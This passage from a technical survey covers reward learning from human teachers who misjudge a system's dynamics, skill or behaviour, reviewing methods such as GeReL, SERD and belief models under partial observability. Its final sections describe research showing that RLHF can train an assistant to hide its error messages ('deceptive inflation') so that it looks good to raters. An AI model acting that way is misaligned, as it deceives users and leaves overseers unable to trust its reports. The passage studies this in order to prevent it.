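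$$\delta_i(s,a) = Q_i(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T_H(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\big]$$

must be zero for every state and action. The values then have to be those of someone who wants $R_i$ and believes $T_H$.

One way to satisfy the constraint is to solve the whole planning problem again for every candidate $T_H$. Rawat and Rust describe a long-established method in economics that works like this, and explain that it becomes very slow when there are many states. Reddy and colleagues use the penalty method instead. It drops the constraint and adds a charge for breaking it:

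$$\text{cost} = -\sum_{i}\sum_{(s,a)\in D_i} \log \pi_i(a \mid s) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2}\sum_{i}\sum_{s,a}\delta_i(s,a)^2$$

The learner can now improve the values and the beliefs together, in small steps, but the designer has to choose $\rho$. If $\rho$ is too small, the values can drift until the teacher's beliefs no longer justify them, and if it is too large, the teacher's actions have little effect on what the learner infers. Reddy and colleagues used 0.002 in two of their tasks and 2 in another.

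In a task with continuous states, the learner can't check the constraint at every state. It checks a sample of states that a robot acting at random would visit, and it assumes that the teacher expects each action to lead to a single next state.

### Why one task is not enough

With a single target, the learner could suppose that the teacher thinks every action leads straight there. Even policies for many targets may not determine the belief if it is unrestricted. On a 7 by 7 grid with four actions, a belief has 49 × 4 × 49 = 9,604 probabilities. The probabilities for each action in each square must add up to one, so 9,408 are free to vary. A policy has 147 free numbers, three for each square, so the policies for all 49 possible targets have 7,203, fewer than the belief has. Restricting the belief should therefore help.

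Reddy and colleagues' restriction is the action-intent prior, which assumes that the teacher expects only what some real command would do:

$$T_H(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{b} T(s' \mid s,b)\, f(b \mid s,a)$$

The function $f(b \mid s,a)$ is the probability that a teacher who gives command $a$ in state $s$ expects it to do what command $b$ really does. On the grid, describing the teacher's belief this way takes 784 probabilities instead of 9,604. The learner only has to find out which of the four commands' effects the teacher expects from "left", rather than where the teacher thinks "left" leads.

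### Tests with scrambled controls

Reddy and colleagues tested the method on this grid with two simulated teachers who had their controls mixed up. One had the same confusion everywhere, so that "left" might always move the robot down, while the other had a different confusion in each square. The learner received 1,000 demonstrations for each target.

It recovered the consistent confusion much more easily than the other confusion. In both cases, its predictions of what the teacher expected improved with more targets. The action-intent prior made the consistent confusion easier to learn, but its effect on the other confusion varied. This is a little surprising, since the prior can represent both exactly.

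The next test used a belief closer to the ones people really have. A simulated teacher steered a moving point towards a target with arrow keys. Each key changed the point's acceleration, but the teacher thought it set the velocity and that the point would stop as soon as they let go, so they kept overshooting the target. The learner correctly inferred these beliefs from demonstrations with 49 targets. It had to estimate only eight numbers between 0 and 1, and the designers had chosen a form of equation that could represent the teacher's mistake.

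The most important test for reward learning used the grid and the consistent confusion again. The learner first inferred the teacher's beliefs from known targets, then used them in ordinary IRL to infer an unknown reward. The robot did well with the resulting reward, whereas the same IRL method failed when it assumed that the teacher understood the controls. A method that inferred beliefs and reward at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the two-step method. This is good evidence that the correction works when its assumptions hold. But all the teachers in this test were simulated and planned exactly as the learner assumed.

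### Twelve people and a lunar lander

Reddy and colleagues also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, in which they tried to land a craft between two flags. The participants learned the rules and practised for 9 to 18 rounds, then played 45 rounds on their own and 45 with assistance. The study was partly a test of whether the fitted beliefs were good enough to help people, so the goal, a safe landing, was known throughout.

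The learner searched 100 random settings of the game's physics for those that best explained the players' actions. The game's speed mattered most. The players' actions made more sense in a slower game than in the real one.

The assistance used this fitted game as a translator. When a player pressed a key, the computer predicted where the craft would go next in the slower game, then chose the real command that came closest to producing that movement:

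$$a_t = \arg\min_{a}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T_H(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t^{h}) \,\|\, T(\cdot \mid s_t, a)\big)$$

Here $a_t^h$ is the key the player pressed and $a_t$ is the command the craft received. For each new participant, the researchers fitted the beliefs to the unassisted flights of all earlier participants.

With assistance, participants landed successfully much more often and crashed much less often. They also rated the game differently, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

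| | Alone | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per minute | 18 | 84 |
| "I landed between the flags" | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| "I didn't crash" | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| "My intended actions were carried out" | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| "I intuitively understood the physics of the game" | 4.58 | 6.00 |

Reddy and colleagues couldn't observe the real beliefs, so they take the better landings as a reason to trust the fitted ones. But the assistance also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, and a slower craft is easier for anyone to land. The study had no condition that slowed the craft without using the fitted beliefs, so its results don't show how much the beliefs contributed.

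### False belief or slow reactions?

A fitted game that runs slower than the real one doesn't prove that people thought the real one was slow. Someone who understands the physics but reacts late could produce the same key presses, because late presses would suit a craft that had moved less. Someone who plans with a simplified version of the real dynamics, a mental shortcut that Reddy and colleagues mention, could also produce them.

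Some of the evidence favours the explanation that the players held a false belief. They felt that the craft wasn't doing what they intended, and they seemed to underestimate gravity, as did the ten people who played a simpler version of the game for Hong and colleagues. The figures for actions per minute are harder to interpret. Players pressed a key every 0.7 seconds with assistance and every 3.3 seconds without it, so finger speed clearly wasn't what limited them when they played unassisted. But the assisted craft moved more slowly, which gave them more time to decide what to do.

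After each session, the researchers fitted a separate model to that participant's unassisted flights and got the same result as for the group. A widespread misconception or a common limit on reaction time could explain this.

A simple experiment could separate the two explanations. If the game paused before every key press, a slow player who understood the physics would land well, but a player with a false belief would still misjudge the fall. The researchers could also freeze the picture and ask players to mark where the craft would be one second later.

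Whether the teacher misjudges gravity or only reacts slowly matters when the learner uses the fitted beliefs to interpret a different kind of feedback. A person who misjudges gravity will probably also misjudge it when rating a planned flight. Slow reactions don't affect ratings, so if the teacher was only slow, correcting the ratings for a belief in weak gravity would add an error.

### From behaviour straight to reward

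*Supervised Reward Inference*, a newer method, also relies on known goals but doesn't work out what the teacher believes. It trains a neural network on examples of behaviour paired with the true reward. Given new behaviour, the network condenses a set of recorded movements into a short code for the task, then uses this code to predict the reward in any state. A false belief doesn't matter as long as it affects behaviour in the same way during training and use.

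The tests used a simulated robot arm and several kinds of bad demonstrator. One always reached for a point some distance from the real goal. In the most extreme version, it reached for the goal's mirror image, much as if the controls were reversed. Even then, the network inferred good rewards, because each wrong point still corresponded to one right goal. In a pick-and-place task, the network learned from demonstrators who only gestured towards the goal and never touched the object. A robot trained on the inferred reward covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward.

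The method also recovered close to the maximum reward on the mazes of Shah and colleagues from every kind of demonstrator, including the overconfident and underconfident ones. *Supervised Reward Inference* suggests that inferring the reward directly works better than learning the planner first, because it avoids errors in the learned planner.

Learning the teacher's beliefs this way takes a lot of labelled data. The main robot tests used 1,280 tasks with known rewards, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their reward. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states for each, the score fell from 0.93 to 0.50 on an easier reaching task and from 0.78 to 0.02 on the pick-and-place task. Such data is easy to generate in a simulator but hard to get from people.

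Leaving out the belief also makes a method harder to update when the teacher's belief changes. If a teacher learns that the edge is safe, a method with an explicit belief can change one number. A network that has built the old fear into its general model of how people behave would need new examples from the better-informed teacher. The designer also can't find out from the network what the teacher has misunderstood.

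### Inferring beliefs and reward together

If a teacher doesn't have time for practice tasks or doesn't adopt the assigned goals, the learner can instead treat both the beliefs and the reward as unknown from the start. But then a false belief can again look just like an unusual preference. For the 7 by 7 grid, Rawat and Rust's formula gives 9,752 unknown numbers for the rewards, beliefs and discount factor, while the behaviour provides 147, so the rest has to come from the learner's assumptions.

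The forerunner of these methods is Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics, or SERD, by Herman and colleagues. It starts with a guess at the reward and the dynamics, works out how a teacher with those goals and beliefs would act, and then adjusts all the numbers to make the recorded behaviour more probable. For any one of these numbers, $\theta$, the adjustment depends on

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(a \mid s)}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial \theta} - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\partial Q(s,a')}{\partial \theta}\right]$$

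The right-hand side is positive if increasing $\theta$ raises the value of the teacher's action relative to the average alternative. Changing either a reward or a belief can do this. If a teacher keeps going to a certain square, the method can raise the reward there or raise the probability the teacher is assumed to give to their actions leading somewhere good.

Herman and colleagues kept the believed and true dynamics equal in their experiments, which made the problem easier because the robot's recorded movements were then direct evidence about the teacher's belief. Later researchers had to adapt their method, SERD, before they could compare it with methods for mistaken teachers.

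### Learning from ratings

Gong and Zhang designed their method, Generalized Reward Learning or GeReL, for people who can't demonstrate a task but can rate the robot's attempts. In their model, a teacher first imagines how the robot ought to behave, given the teacher's own reward and beliefs. The teacher then rates an attempt by how well it matches. For an attempt with $n$ steps, the expected rating is

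$$\text{rating} = \text{rating}_{\max} \times \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/n}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy the teacher has in mind. The product is the probability of the robot's actions under that policy, and the root stops long attempts from getting lower ratings just for being long. If the teacher would have taken the robot's three actions with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the expected rating on a scale up to 5 is about 2.2. One surprising move therefore costs the robot more than half the marks. The real rating varies around this figure with Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise.

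A good attempt can therefore get a bad rating. The fearful teacher would choose the path along the edge only 6.5% of the time, so a robot that walks it safely should get a rating of about 0.3 out of 5.

The formula also predicts a lower rating when two moves are equally good, because the teacher's imagined policy gives each a probability of at most one half. If a robot always has two perfect moves to choose from and always makes one of them, it can expect at most 2.5 out of 5. This happens often on an open grid, where a robot that has to go up and to the right can usually start with either. Real people probably don't mark the robot down for having another good option.

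### How GeReL finds a belief and a reward

The learner estimates the posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of reward and belief given the ratings. It can't calculate this exactly, so GeReL uses variational inference, which searches a family of simpler distributions for the one closest to the posterior.

GeReL uses a Gaussian as the simple distribution for the reward weights. It learns the Gaussian's centre, while the designer fixes the width. For the teacher's beliefs, it uses a Dirichlet distribution for each combination of state and action. A Dirichlet distribution describes uncertainty about a list of probabilities, and its parameters act roughly like counts of past events. With parameters of 9 for a safe step and 1 for a slip, the learner's best guess is that the teacher expects a slip one time in ten. With 90 and 1, the guess would be about one in ninety,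 and the learner would be much surer of it.

GeReL adjusts the centre of the Gaussian and the tallies of the Dirichlet distributions, together called $q$, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\text{ratings}, w, T_H) - \log q(w, T_H)\big]$$

where $w$ stands for the reward weights. The first term favours combinations that explain the ratings and were plausible to begin with. The second discourages the learner from putting all its confidence in one combination.

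GeReL uses black-box variational inference to adjust $q$. It draws random combinations of reward and belief from the current $q$. For each one, it works out the policy the teacher would have in mind and predicts the ratings. It then shifts $q$ towards the combinations that scored better than expected. The method works with almost any planner because it doesn't need to calculate how a small change in a belief would alter the teacher's plan. The random draws make each adjustment noisy, and Gong and Zhang reduce this noise by subtracting a term that averages zero.

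GeReL treats its uncertainty about the reward as independent of its uncertainty about the teacher's beliefs. This makes the calculation manageable, but it hides the most important ambiguity. At the edge, the ratings might fit either a teacher who dislikes detours and fears slipping or one who likes detours and doesn't fear slipping. The learner should conclude that one of these descriptions is true. Independent distributions can't express this because they would also include a teacher who likes detours and fears slipping, and one who does neither. The learner therefore tends to settle on one of the good explanations, depending on its starting point and prior assumptions, and will seem more confident in it than the evidence justifies.

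### Reversed controls and a coffee robot

Gong and Zhang tested GeReL on a 7 by 7 grid with a reward in one corner and a penalty in another. The simulated teacher thought "up" and "down" were reversed in one test and was wrong about all four directions in another. The table shows how far the results were from the truth, so lower figures are better.

| Method | Reward error, up and down reversed | Belief error, up and down reversed | Reward error, all directions wrong | Belief error, all directions wrong |
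|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeReL | 12.17 | 0.06 | 12.61 | 0.08 |
| Variant of SERD | 16.43 | 0.38 | 17.62 | 0.57 |
| GeReL without belief learning | 26.72 | 0.56 | 23.96 | 0.91 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 23.32 | 0.56 | 28.02 | 0.91 |

GeReL recovered the beliefs almost perfectly but only about halved the reward error. Part of the remaining error is in the size of the rewards. GeReL and the SERD variant got the relative pattern right, which is what the robot mainly needs. They learned high rewards near the good corner and low ones near the bad corner. The two methods that assumed the true dynamics learned the opposite pattern.

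The comparison is a little uneven because maximum-entropy IRL learned from demonstrations while the other methods learned from ratings, and the simulated ratings had the same Gaussian noise that GeReL assumes. GeReL's advantage over methods with no belief model is probably too large for these details to explain, but they could account for some of its lead over SERD.

Gong and Zhang tested the method with real people in the coffee-carrying robot study. They recruited 20 people online to rate the humanoid version and 20 to rate the wheeled one. They kept 12 in each group after excluding those who gave a random attempt a good rating or finished in under three minutes. Both groups watched the same seven attempts, so only the robot's appearance differed.

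Gong and Zhang made the humanoid less likely to spill than the wheeled robot, although people expected the opposite. From people's ratings, GeReL inferred that they thought the humanoid was more likely to spill and that they cared more about keeping it dry. Both inferences matched the answers people gave before watching. Without belief learning, the method inferred that people cared more about keeping the wheeled robot dry.

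This is encouraging because the researchers compared the learned reward with what real people had said about their own preferences. But they checked only whether the humanoid group came out higher or lower than the other group, and random guessing would get both directions right one time in four. Participants also answered on a five-point scale, so the study can't show whether GeReL got the strength of anyone's preference right.

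Seven ratings per person is very little data. The task has six yes-or-no features, such as whether it is raining and whether the robot has the coffee, so it can have up to 64 states. The learner has to estimate a belief for every action in each state, so most of these estimates must have come from the starting assumptions rather than the ratings.

### How much should the learner trust the teacher?

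A learner that infers both unknowns needs some view of how accurate the teacher is likely to be. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a number, $\lambda$, that the designer can set. Their learner chooses the reward and the believed dynamics to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s') \sim D}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s) + \lambda \log T_H(s' \mid s,a)\big]$$

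where $D$ is the recorded data. The first term measures how well the reward and beliefs explain the teacher's actions. The second measures how well the beliefs predict what the robot then did. When $\lambda$ is close to zero, the teacher can believe almost anything. When it is very large, the beliefs have to match the recorded movements, which is nearly the matched-dynamics assumption.

One experiment compared three settings of $\lambda$ on a 5 by 5 grid. The learner watched an expert who understood the grid make 100 trips from one corner to the opposite one. It then divided the reward among the squares, and the far corner should have received all of it. The corner received 21% with $\lambda = 0.001$, which roughly corresponds to SERD. It received 43% with $\lambda = 0.5$ and 41% with $\lambda = 10$, and most of the rest went to nearby squares.

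The learned beliefs explain the poor result at the lowest setting. The learner wrongly inferred that the expert expected to move diagonally towards the goal, which the grid didn't allow. Wei and colleagues explain that without a check on the beliefs, the learner can't distinguish a high reward from a falsely optimistic expectation.

A high $\lambda$ prevents this error but, like any strong prior that the teacher's beliefs are close to the truth, can bring back the error that the method was supposed to correct. On the edge map alone, even a small $\lambda$ makes the learner choose the detour-lover over the fearful teacher. The first term can't separate the two, and the second favours a teacher who expects no slips, because the robot never slips.

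The prior does less harm if the learner already knows from another map that the detour is worth −4. With $\lambda = 1$, the learner correctly infers that the teacher expects a slip 33% of the time. The estimate falls to 30% with $\lambda = 10$ and 21% with $\lambda = 100$. Moderate trust in the teacher helps only when the data contain enough evidence to outweigh it.

Wei and colleagues were mainly interested in a different benefit of a high $\lambda$. Recorded data never cover every situation, and a robot that plans with a model of the world may exploit the model's errors in the situations they miss. In their method, the model's dynamics have to be accurate where there are data, but elsewhere the learner makes them as unfavourable to the robot as it can. The robot therefore learns to stay in situations that the data cover. On nine standard tests with simulated walking and running robots,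 their methods beat all the others in six and came very close to the best in two more.

These results don't show that the method works with mistaken teachers, because the demonstrators in the tests were experts. The estimated "beliefs" also become pessimistic wherever data are missing, which is a safety measure rather than a description of what anyone believes. The paper's guarantee on the robot's performance weakens as $T_H$ moves away from $T$, and it applies to a robot that uses the policy computed with the estimated beliefs. With a fearful teacher, that policy takes the detour even if the learner has recovered the fear exactly. The robot has to plan again with the true dynamics to benefit from knowing about the fear. Wei and colleagues leave the choice of a suitable prior for biased human demonstrators to future work.

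### Small worlds and simple beliefs

Most of these methods have handled only small problems. SERD needs a list of all the states, and each pass of its calculation takes a number of operations proportional to the square of the number of state–action pairs for each parameter it learns. With 10,000 positions and five actions, that is 2.5 billion operations per parameter in each pass. GeReL also keeps a separate belief for each state and action.

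Reddy and colleagues can handle continuous states, but only by describing the teacher's belief with seven or eight numbers. They say a more detailed description would need a better way to rule out absurd explanations than the two they propose. They think their method could be extended to continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel, but Wei and colleagues consider this far from straightforward. Wei and colleagues' own methods work with continuous states and actions, but training can be unstable, with performance alternating between good and mediocre.

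Researchers have scaled up reward learning much further than belief learning. The largest published use of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of learned a reward function with 360 million parameters from 110 million Google Maps trips. None of the work described here fits a belief model to people on anything like that scale. Economists usually avoid having to learn beliefs by assuming "rational expectations", which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. This is the same as the matched-dynamics assumption, and Rawat and Rust call it a strong one.

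### Beliefs that change during teaching

All these methods also assume that the teacher's beliefs stay the same while the learner collects data. The experiments were designed to make this likely. Gong and Zhang showed people only seven attempts so that they would have little chance to improve their understanding of the robot. Reddy and colleagues varied the order of the assisted and unassisted rounds so that practice wouldn't distort the comparison.

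An outdated belief model can be worse than none. Suppose the learner has correctly inferred that the teacher expects a slip one time in three, but after watching the robot, the teacher expects a slip only one time in ten. The teacher now values the edge at 8 and the detour at 6. A learner using the old belief calculates that the teacher values the edge at 3.33, so it must set the detour's worth at −8.67 to explain the same choices. A learner that assumed the teacher knew the edge was safe would infer −2. The true value is −4, so the error is 4.67 with the outdated belief and 2 with no belief model.

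The designer could occasionally repeat the known tasks to check whether the teacher's belief has changed, or model the belief as changing gradually. Both approaches need more data, and the second gives the learner another way to mistake the effect of a preference for a change in belief.

### The assumed planner

Each method that infers beliefs also needs a model of how the teacher turns beliefs into actions. Reddy et al., Herman et al., and Wei et al. all assume that the teacher follows the soft Bellman equations. GeReL uses a different planner, and Gong and Zhang attribute SERD's larger errors in their tests to the soft equations, which they say smooth out the differences between high and low rewards. If so, a learner that correctly accounts for the teacher's false beliefs can still lose accuracy by using the wrong model of how the teacher plans.

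The mistake can also distort the learner's estimate of the teacher's belief. Suppose a teacher expects a slip one time in three but chooses more carelessly than the learner assumes, with $\beta = 0.5$ instead of 1. On a task where the detour carries a known penalty of 4, this teacher takes it 79% of the time. That is less often than the learner would predict from the teacher's true belief, so it concludes that the teacher expects a slip only about 27% of the time.

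This may do no harm if the teacher is equally careless in the next task and the stakes are similar. But suppose the next task is a choice between two edge-free routes, one with an extra detour. Fear doesn't affect this choice, and the careless teacher takes the longer route 12% of the time. The learner still assumes $\beta = 1$, so it estimates the penalty for a detour as 2 instead of 4, however well it has learned the teacher's beliefs.

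## What if the teacher misjudges the robot's skill or what it did?

The methods for inferring a teacher's beliefs deal with beliefs about what an action does. A teacher can be right about that and still misjudge how well the robot will act afterwards, or what it has just done.

Suppose the ground along the edge is firm and the teacher knows it. The teacher may still expect a clumsy robot to steer into the hole one time in three. The edge is then worth 3.33 to them, the same as if the ground were slippery, so their choices look the same in both cases, although training can fix only the clumsiness. A teacher who understands the dynamics can also be wrong about the robot's trajectory, for example if they watch through a camera that shows the robot reaching the goal but not the vase it broke on the way.

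Misjudging a system's skill and misjudging what it did matter most for RLHF, because the system gets better or worse during training and teachers often can't see or check all of its work.

### Preferences that depend on skill

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can reach its destination by a quick route along the edge of a cliff or a slow route far from it. The car should take the quick route if it can repeat the cliff drive exactly and drive perfectly afterwards. A teacher who expects this will prefer a recording of the cliff drive. If the trained car is less skilful than the teacher expected, it may drive off the cliff as a result of that preference.

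The usual model of comparisons counts only the rewards within each recording. The newer regret-based model compares each action with the best one, assuming that the robot will behave perfectly from then on. Dandekar and colleagues replace perfect behaviour with whatever behaviour the teacher expects:

$$P(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-) = \frac{\exp\big(\alpha \sum_{\sigma^+} \gamma^t A^{\pi_b}(s_t,a_t)\big)}{\exp\big(\alpha \sum_{\sigma^+} \gamma^t A^{\pi_b}(s_t,a_t)\big) + \exp\big(\alpha \sum_{\sigma^-} \gamma^t A^{\pi_b}(s_t,a_t)\big)}$$

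Here $\sigma^+$ and $\sigma^-$ are the two recordings, $\alpha$ has the same role as $\beta$, and $\pi_b$ is the policy the teacher imagines the robot will follow after training. The advantage, $A = Q - V$, measures how much better an action is than the imagined robot's average choice in that state.

For example, two teachers with the same reward function and the same beliefs about the ground each compare a clip of the robot stepping onto the firm edge with a clip of it starting the detour. Both clips begin in the same place, so $V$ cancels out. With $\alpha = 1$, the teacher who imagines a perfect robot prefers the edge clip 98.2% of the time, and the teacher who imagines the clumsy robot prefers the detour clip 93.5% of the time.

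### Which belief should the teacher hold?

The robot's skill after training depends partly on the teacher's labels, so Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief by its results rather than its accuracy. Of all the possible ways to label a fixed set of pairs of clips, an ideal belief would lead the teacher to one that trains the robot to earn the most reward. They don't suggest that anyone calculate this belief in practice.

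The ideal teacher assumes perfect behaviour if comparisons are unlimited and noiseless and the robot can learn any policy. That assumption may not be ideal if the robot has limits that training can't remove, such as unreliable motors or a network too small to represent the best policy.

The paper's main theorem concerns a teacher who is wrong about the value of one action in one state. If the teacher's value differs from the ideal one by $\delta$, the trained robot's expected return $J$ satisfies

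$$J_{\text{trained}} \;\ge\; J_{\text{best}} - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

If the teacher misjudges the value of one action in one state by $\delta$, this can reduce the robot's discounted return by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for an error of 1 at $\gamma = 0.9$. The error does harm only if it makes a worse action look like the best one. The robot then takes the worse action in that state and behaves as before everywhere else. It loses at most $\delta$ on each visit, so even if it never left the state, its discounted losses would add up to at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. If the teacher makes several such errors, $\delta$ is the largest of them. A tighter version of the bound weights each error by how often the robot visits the state, so an error about a rarely visited state has little effect.

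The proof assumes that each clip lasts one step, that the teacher's answers contain no noise, and that the robot stores a separate choice for each state and obeys every label. Dandekar and colleagues also derive a bound for noisy answers, which they offer as a qualitative guide. They do not derive one for neural networks, where a label about one state can change behaviour in others.

The proof also needs the ideal belief to be accurate, and the definition doesn't guarantee this. In another of the paper's examples, a safe action earns 0 and a risky one leads to a state where the robot either wins or loses. Suppose winning is worth 1 and losing −1, $\gamma = 0.9$, and the trained robot would always win. Any teacher who expects it to win more than half the time gives the right label, so all those beliefs count as ideal. A teacher who expects it to win 49% of the time gives the wrong label, but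 values the risky action only about 0.018 less than a teacher with the nearest ideal belief would. The bound on the loss is then about 0.18, but the robot loses 0.9. If $\delta$ is measured from the accurate belief instead, it is about 0.92 and the bound is 9.2, which holds but is about ten times the actual loss.

### The most accurate teacher is not always the best

Dandekar and colleagues then simulated a limited robot on a 7 by 7 grid. Two cliff squares lay between the start and the goal along one side of the grid. The reward was 200 for reaching the goal and −200 for falling off a cliff. Whatever the robot learned, it would make a random move with a fixed probability, called the action noise. The training data came from 100 random trajectories, labelled by simulated teachers who assumed various levels of action noise. The table shows the average return of the trained robots.

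| Noise the teacher assumes | Real noise 0 | Real noise 0.1 | Real noise 0.3 | Real noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The accurate teacher did best in three of the four columns. When the real noise was 0.5, the robot scored −8.45 if its teacher assumed no noise and −7.36 if its teacher assumed 0.5. Dandekar and colleagues explain that the overconfident teacher's labels led the robot to walk near the cliffs, where it often fell.

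The exception is the column for noise of 0.1, where the accurate teacher scored 1.47 and the teacher who assumed no noise scored 3.11. In every column, labels from the teacher who assumed noise of 0.1 produced a worse robot than labels from the teacher who assumed no noise. Those labels may have been harder to learn from, whatever the robot's skill.

Returns also didn't fall steadily as the teacher's belief moved away from the truth. The perfect robot did better with a teacher who assumed noise of 0.5 than with one who assumed 0.3. It also lost more from being underrated (4.4 to 6.2 points) than the noisiest robot lost from being overrated (0.8 to 3.6 points), the reverse of what the cliff road might suggest. The simulation shows that misjudging skill can lower returns, but it doesn't support a simple rule that teachers should match their beliefs to the robot's actual skill.

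### Do people take skill into account?

The cliff-walking trial by Shaheen and colleagues changed people's beliefs about the ground, whereas Dandekar and colleagues tried to change beliefs about the driver. They randomly assigned people to watch a video of a simulated car driving well, a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, or no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving on the same route for the same length of time, but one was faster and left less room for error. In one pair, for example, the car overtook a slow vehicle in one clip and stayed behind it in the other.

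The researchers collected data from 259 people, of whom 146 passed the quality checks, and then dropped 8 at random to leave 46 in each group. People who had seen the bad driving preferred the cautious clips more than people who had seen the good driving ($p = 0.015$). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If you picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the person who had seen bad driving would be 31 percentage points more likely than the other to have the stronger preference for the cautious clips.

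Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video ($p = 0.229$ for bad driving and 0.847 for good). The study therefore can't show which video had the effect, or whether people normally overrate or underrate such a car.

To check that the videos had changed beliefs, the researchers asked people what skills the car still needed and had GPT-4 rate their answers for safety concerns. The answers were more negative after the bad driving. This is useful support, but the study's data selection is a weakness. It excluded 44% of participants after they had seen a video, and it used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. If the videos affected people's confidence or attention, the remaining groups may have differed in more than their beliefs. The researchers also didn't train a car on the labels, so we don't know how much the change in preferences would matter on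 the road.

### Feedback on something that didn't happen

In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was learning to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed from the camera's angle to be holding it, and people approved. A learner that knows where the hand really was will conclude that people like to see a hand in front of a ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating the approval as a response to what people believed had happened. The learner would then correctly conclude that people like the hand to grasp the ball.

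This proposal grew out of work on teachers who see only part of what an AI system does. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, supposed that a teacher who sees the observations $o$ gives each possible trajectory $\xi$ a probability $B(\xi \mid o)$ of having produced them. The teacher then prefers whichever set of observations has the higher expected return:

$$P(o \succ o') = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\Big(-\beta\big[\sum_\xi B(\xi \mid o)\,G(\xi) - \sum_\xi B(\xi \mid o')\,G(\xi)\big]\Big)}$$

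where $G(\xi)$ is the total reward of a trajectory. Standard RLHF leaves out $B$ and treats the teacher's preferences as if they were about the real trajectories. It therefore trains the system to look good.

Lang and colleagues use the example of an assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. Suppose a visible failure is worth −1 to the user, a hidden failure −2 because nobody will fix it, and leaving the computer alone 0. If the user sees a log with no error message and thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the assistant did nothing, the user rates the log at −0.2 on average. That is higher than the −1 for a visible failure, so the assistant learns to hide its errors, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation.

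A suspicious user causes the opposite problem. If successful installations normally leave no message and the user takes silence to mean nothing happened, the assistant learns to fill the log with details the user would rather not read. This is called overjustification: the system gives up real reward to avoid being underrated. Lang and colleagues proved that when each state always looks the same to the teacher, a policy that looks best but isn't must have at least one of these two faults compared with a truly best policy that looks worse.

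They also tested a learner that knew $B$ in four small simulated cases. It found the best policy in three of them, while standard RLHF found it in none. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback in that case fitted several reward functions with different best policies. They also proved that when the feedback leaves no such ambiguity, small errors in the assumed $B$ cause only small errors in the inferred returns. This result is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's theorem about errors in the dynamics, but it assumes there is none of the ambiguity that their theorem depends on.

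### A model of what the teacher believes

People don't really assign probabilities to whole trajectories. Lang and Forré think it more realistic that people notice features, such as whether a piece of computer code works or has a security flaw. Their human belief model has four parts:

- a set of features that matter to the teacher
- the real amount of each feature in every trajectory, $\lambda(\xi)$
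- the amount of each feature that the teacher believes is there after seeing an observation, $\epsilon(o)$
- the set of reward weights, $R$, that the learner considers possible

The same weights determine both the real worth of a trajectory and the teacher's feedback:

$$G(\xi) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\, R_\omega \qquad\qquad \text{feedback}(o) = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\, R_\omega$$

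where $\omega$ runs over the features. The learner uses the right-hand equation to work out the weights from the feedback. It then puts these weights into the left-hand equation to score what really happened.

Lang and Forré give an example about rating code. Suppose working code is worth 3 and a security flaw −10. A teacher who misses the flaw in a working program rates it 3, although its real worth is −7. If the teacher never notices a flaw in any program, the ratings will be the same whether flaws are worth −10 or +10. So even a learner that knew everything about the teacher's beliefs could end up rewarding security flaws.

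Lang and Forré use "ambiguity" to mean what remains unknown. It comes from every change to the weights that would alter the real worth of some trajectory without changing any of the teacher's feedback. They call a belief model with no ambiguity "complete".

In the code example, one more program can remove the ambiguity. If the teacher spots its flaw and rates it −7, the learner can infer that a flaw is worth −10. It can then correct the rating of the program whose flaw the teacher missed. A standard learner would treat the two programs as having the same features but different ratings, 3 and −7. If it knew from other programs that working code is worth 3, its best compromise would be to value a flaw at −5, half the real penalty.

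The teacher can therefore miss some flaws, as long as they sometimes notice each kind. But the learner has to know which flaws the teacher missed, and a designer who knew that could often just tell the teacher.

### Using a model that isn't exactly right

No designer has a complete list of the features a person cares about. Lang and Forré show that the learner can use a substitute for the true belief model if the substitute *covers* it. That is, for any weights the true model allows, the substitute has weights that match the true model's worth for every trajectory and its feedback for every observation. The substitute can use different features. If it is also complete, a learner that uses it will infer the correct worth of every trajectory.

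Suppose the teacher thinks only in terms of "security flaws", while the designer's model distinguishes memory errors from leaked passwords. If the designer's model is right about which flaws the teacher notices, it covers the teacher's model, because it can give both kinds of flaw a weight of −10. But the extra detail can add ambiguity, because if the teacher has noticed only memory errors, the ratings don't determine the weight of a leaked password. The designer could remove this ambiguity by requiring the two weights to be equal. If the teacher minds leaked passwords more, though, the restricted model no longer covers the teacher's, and the theorem no longer applies.

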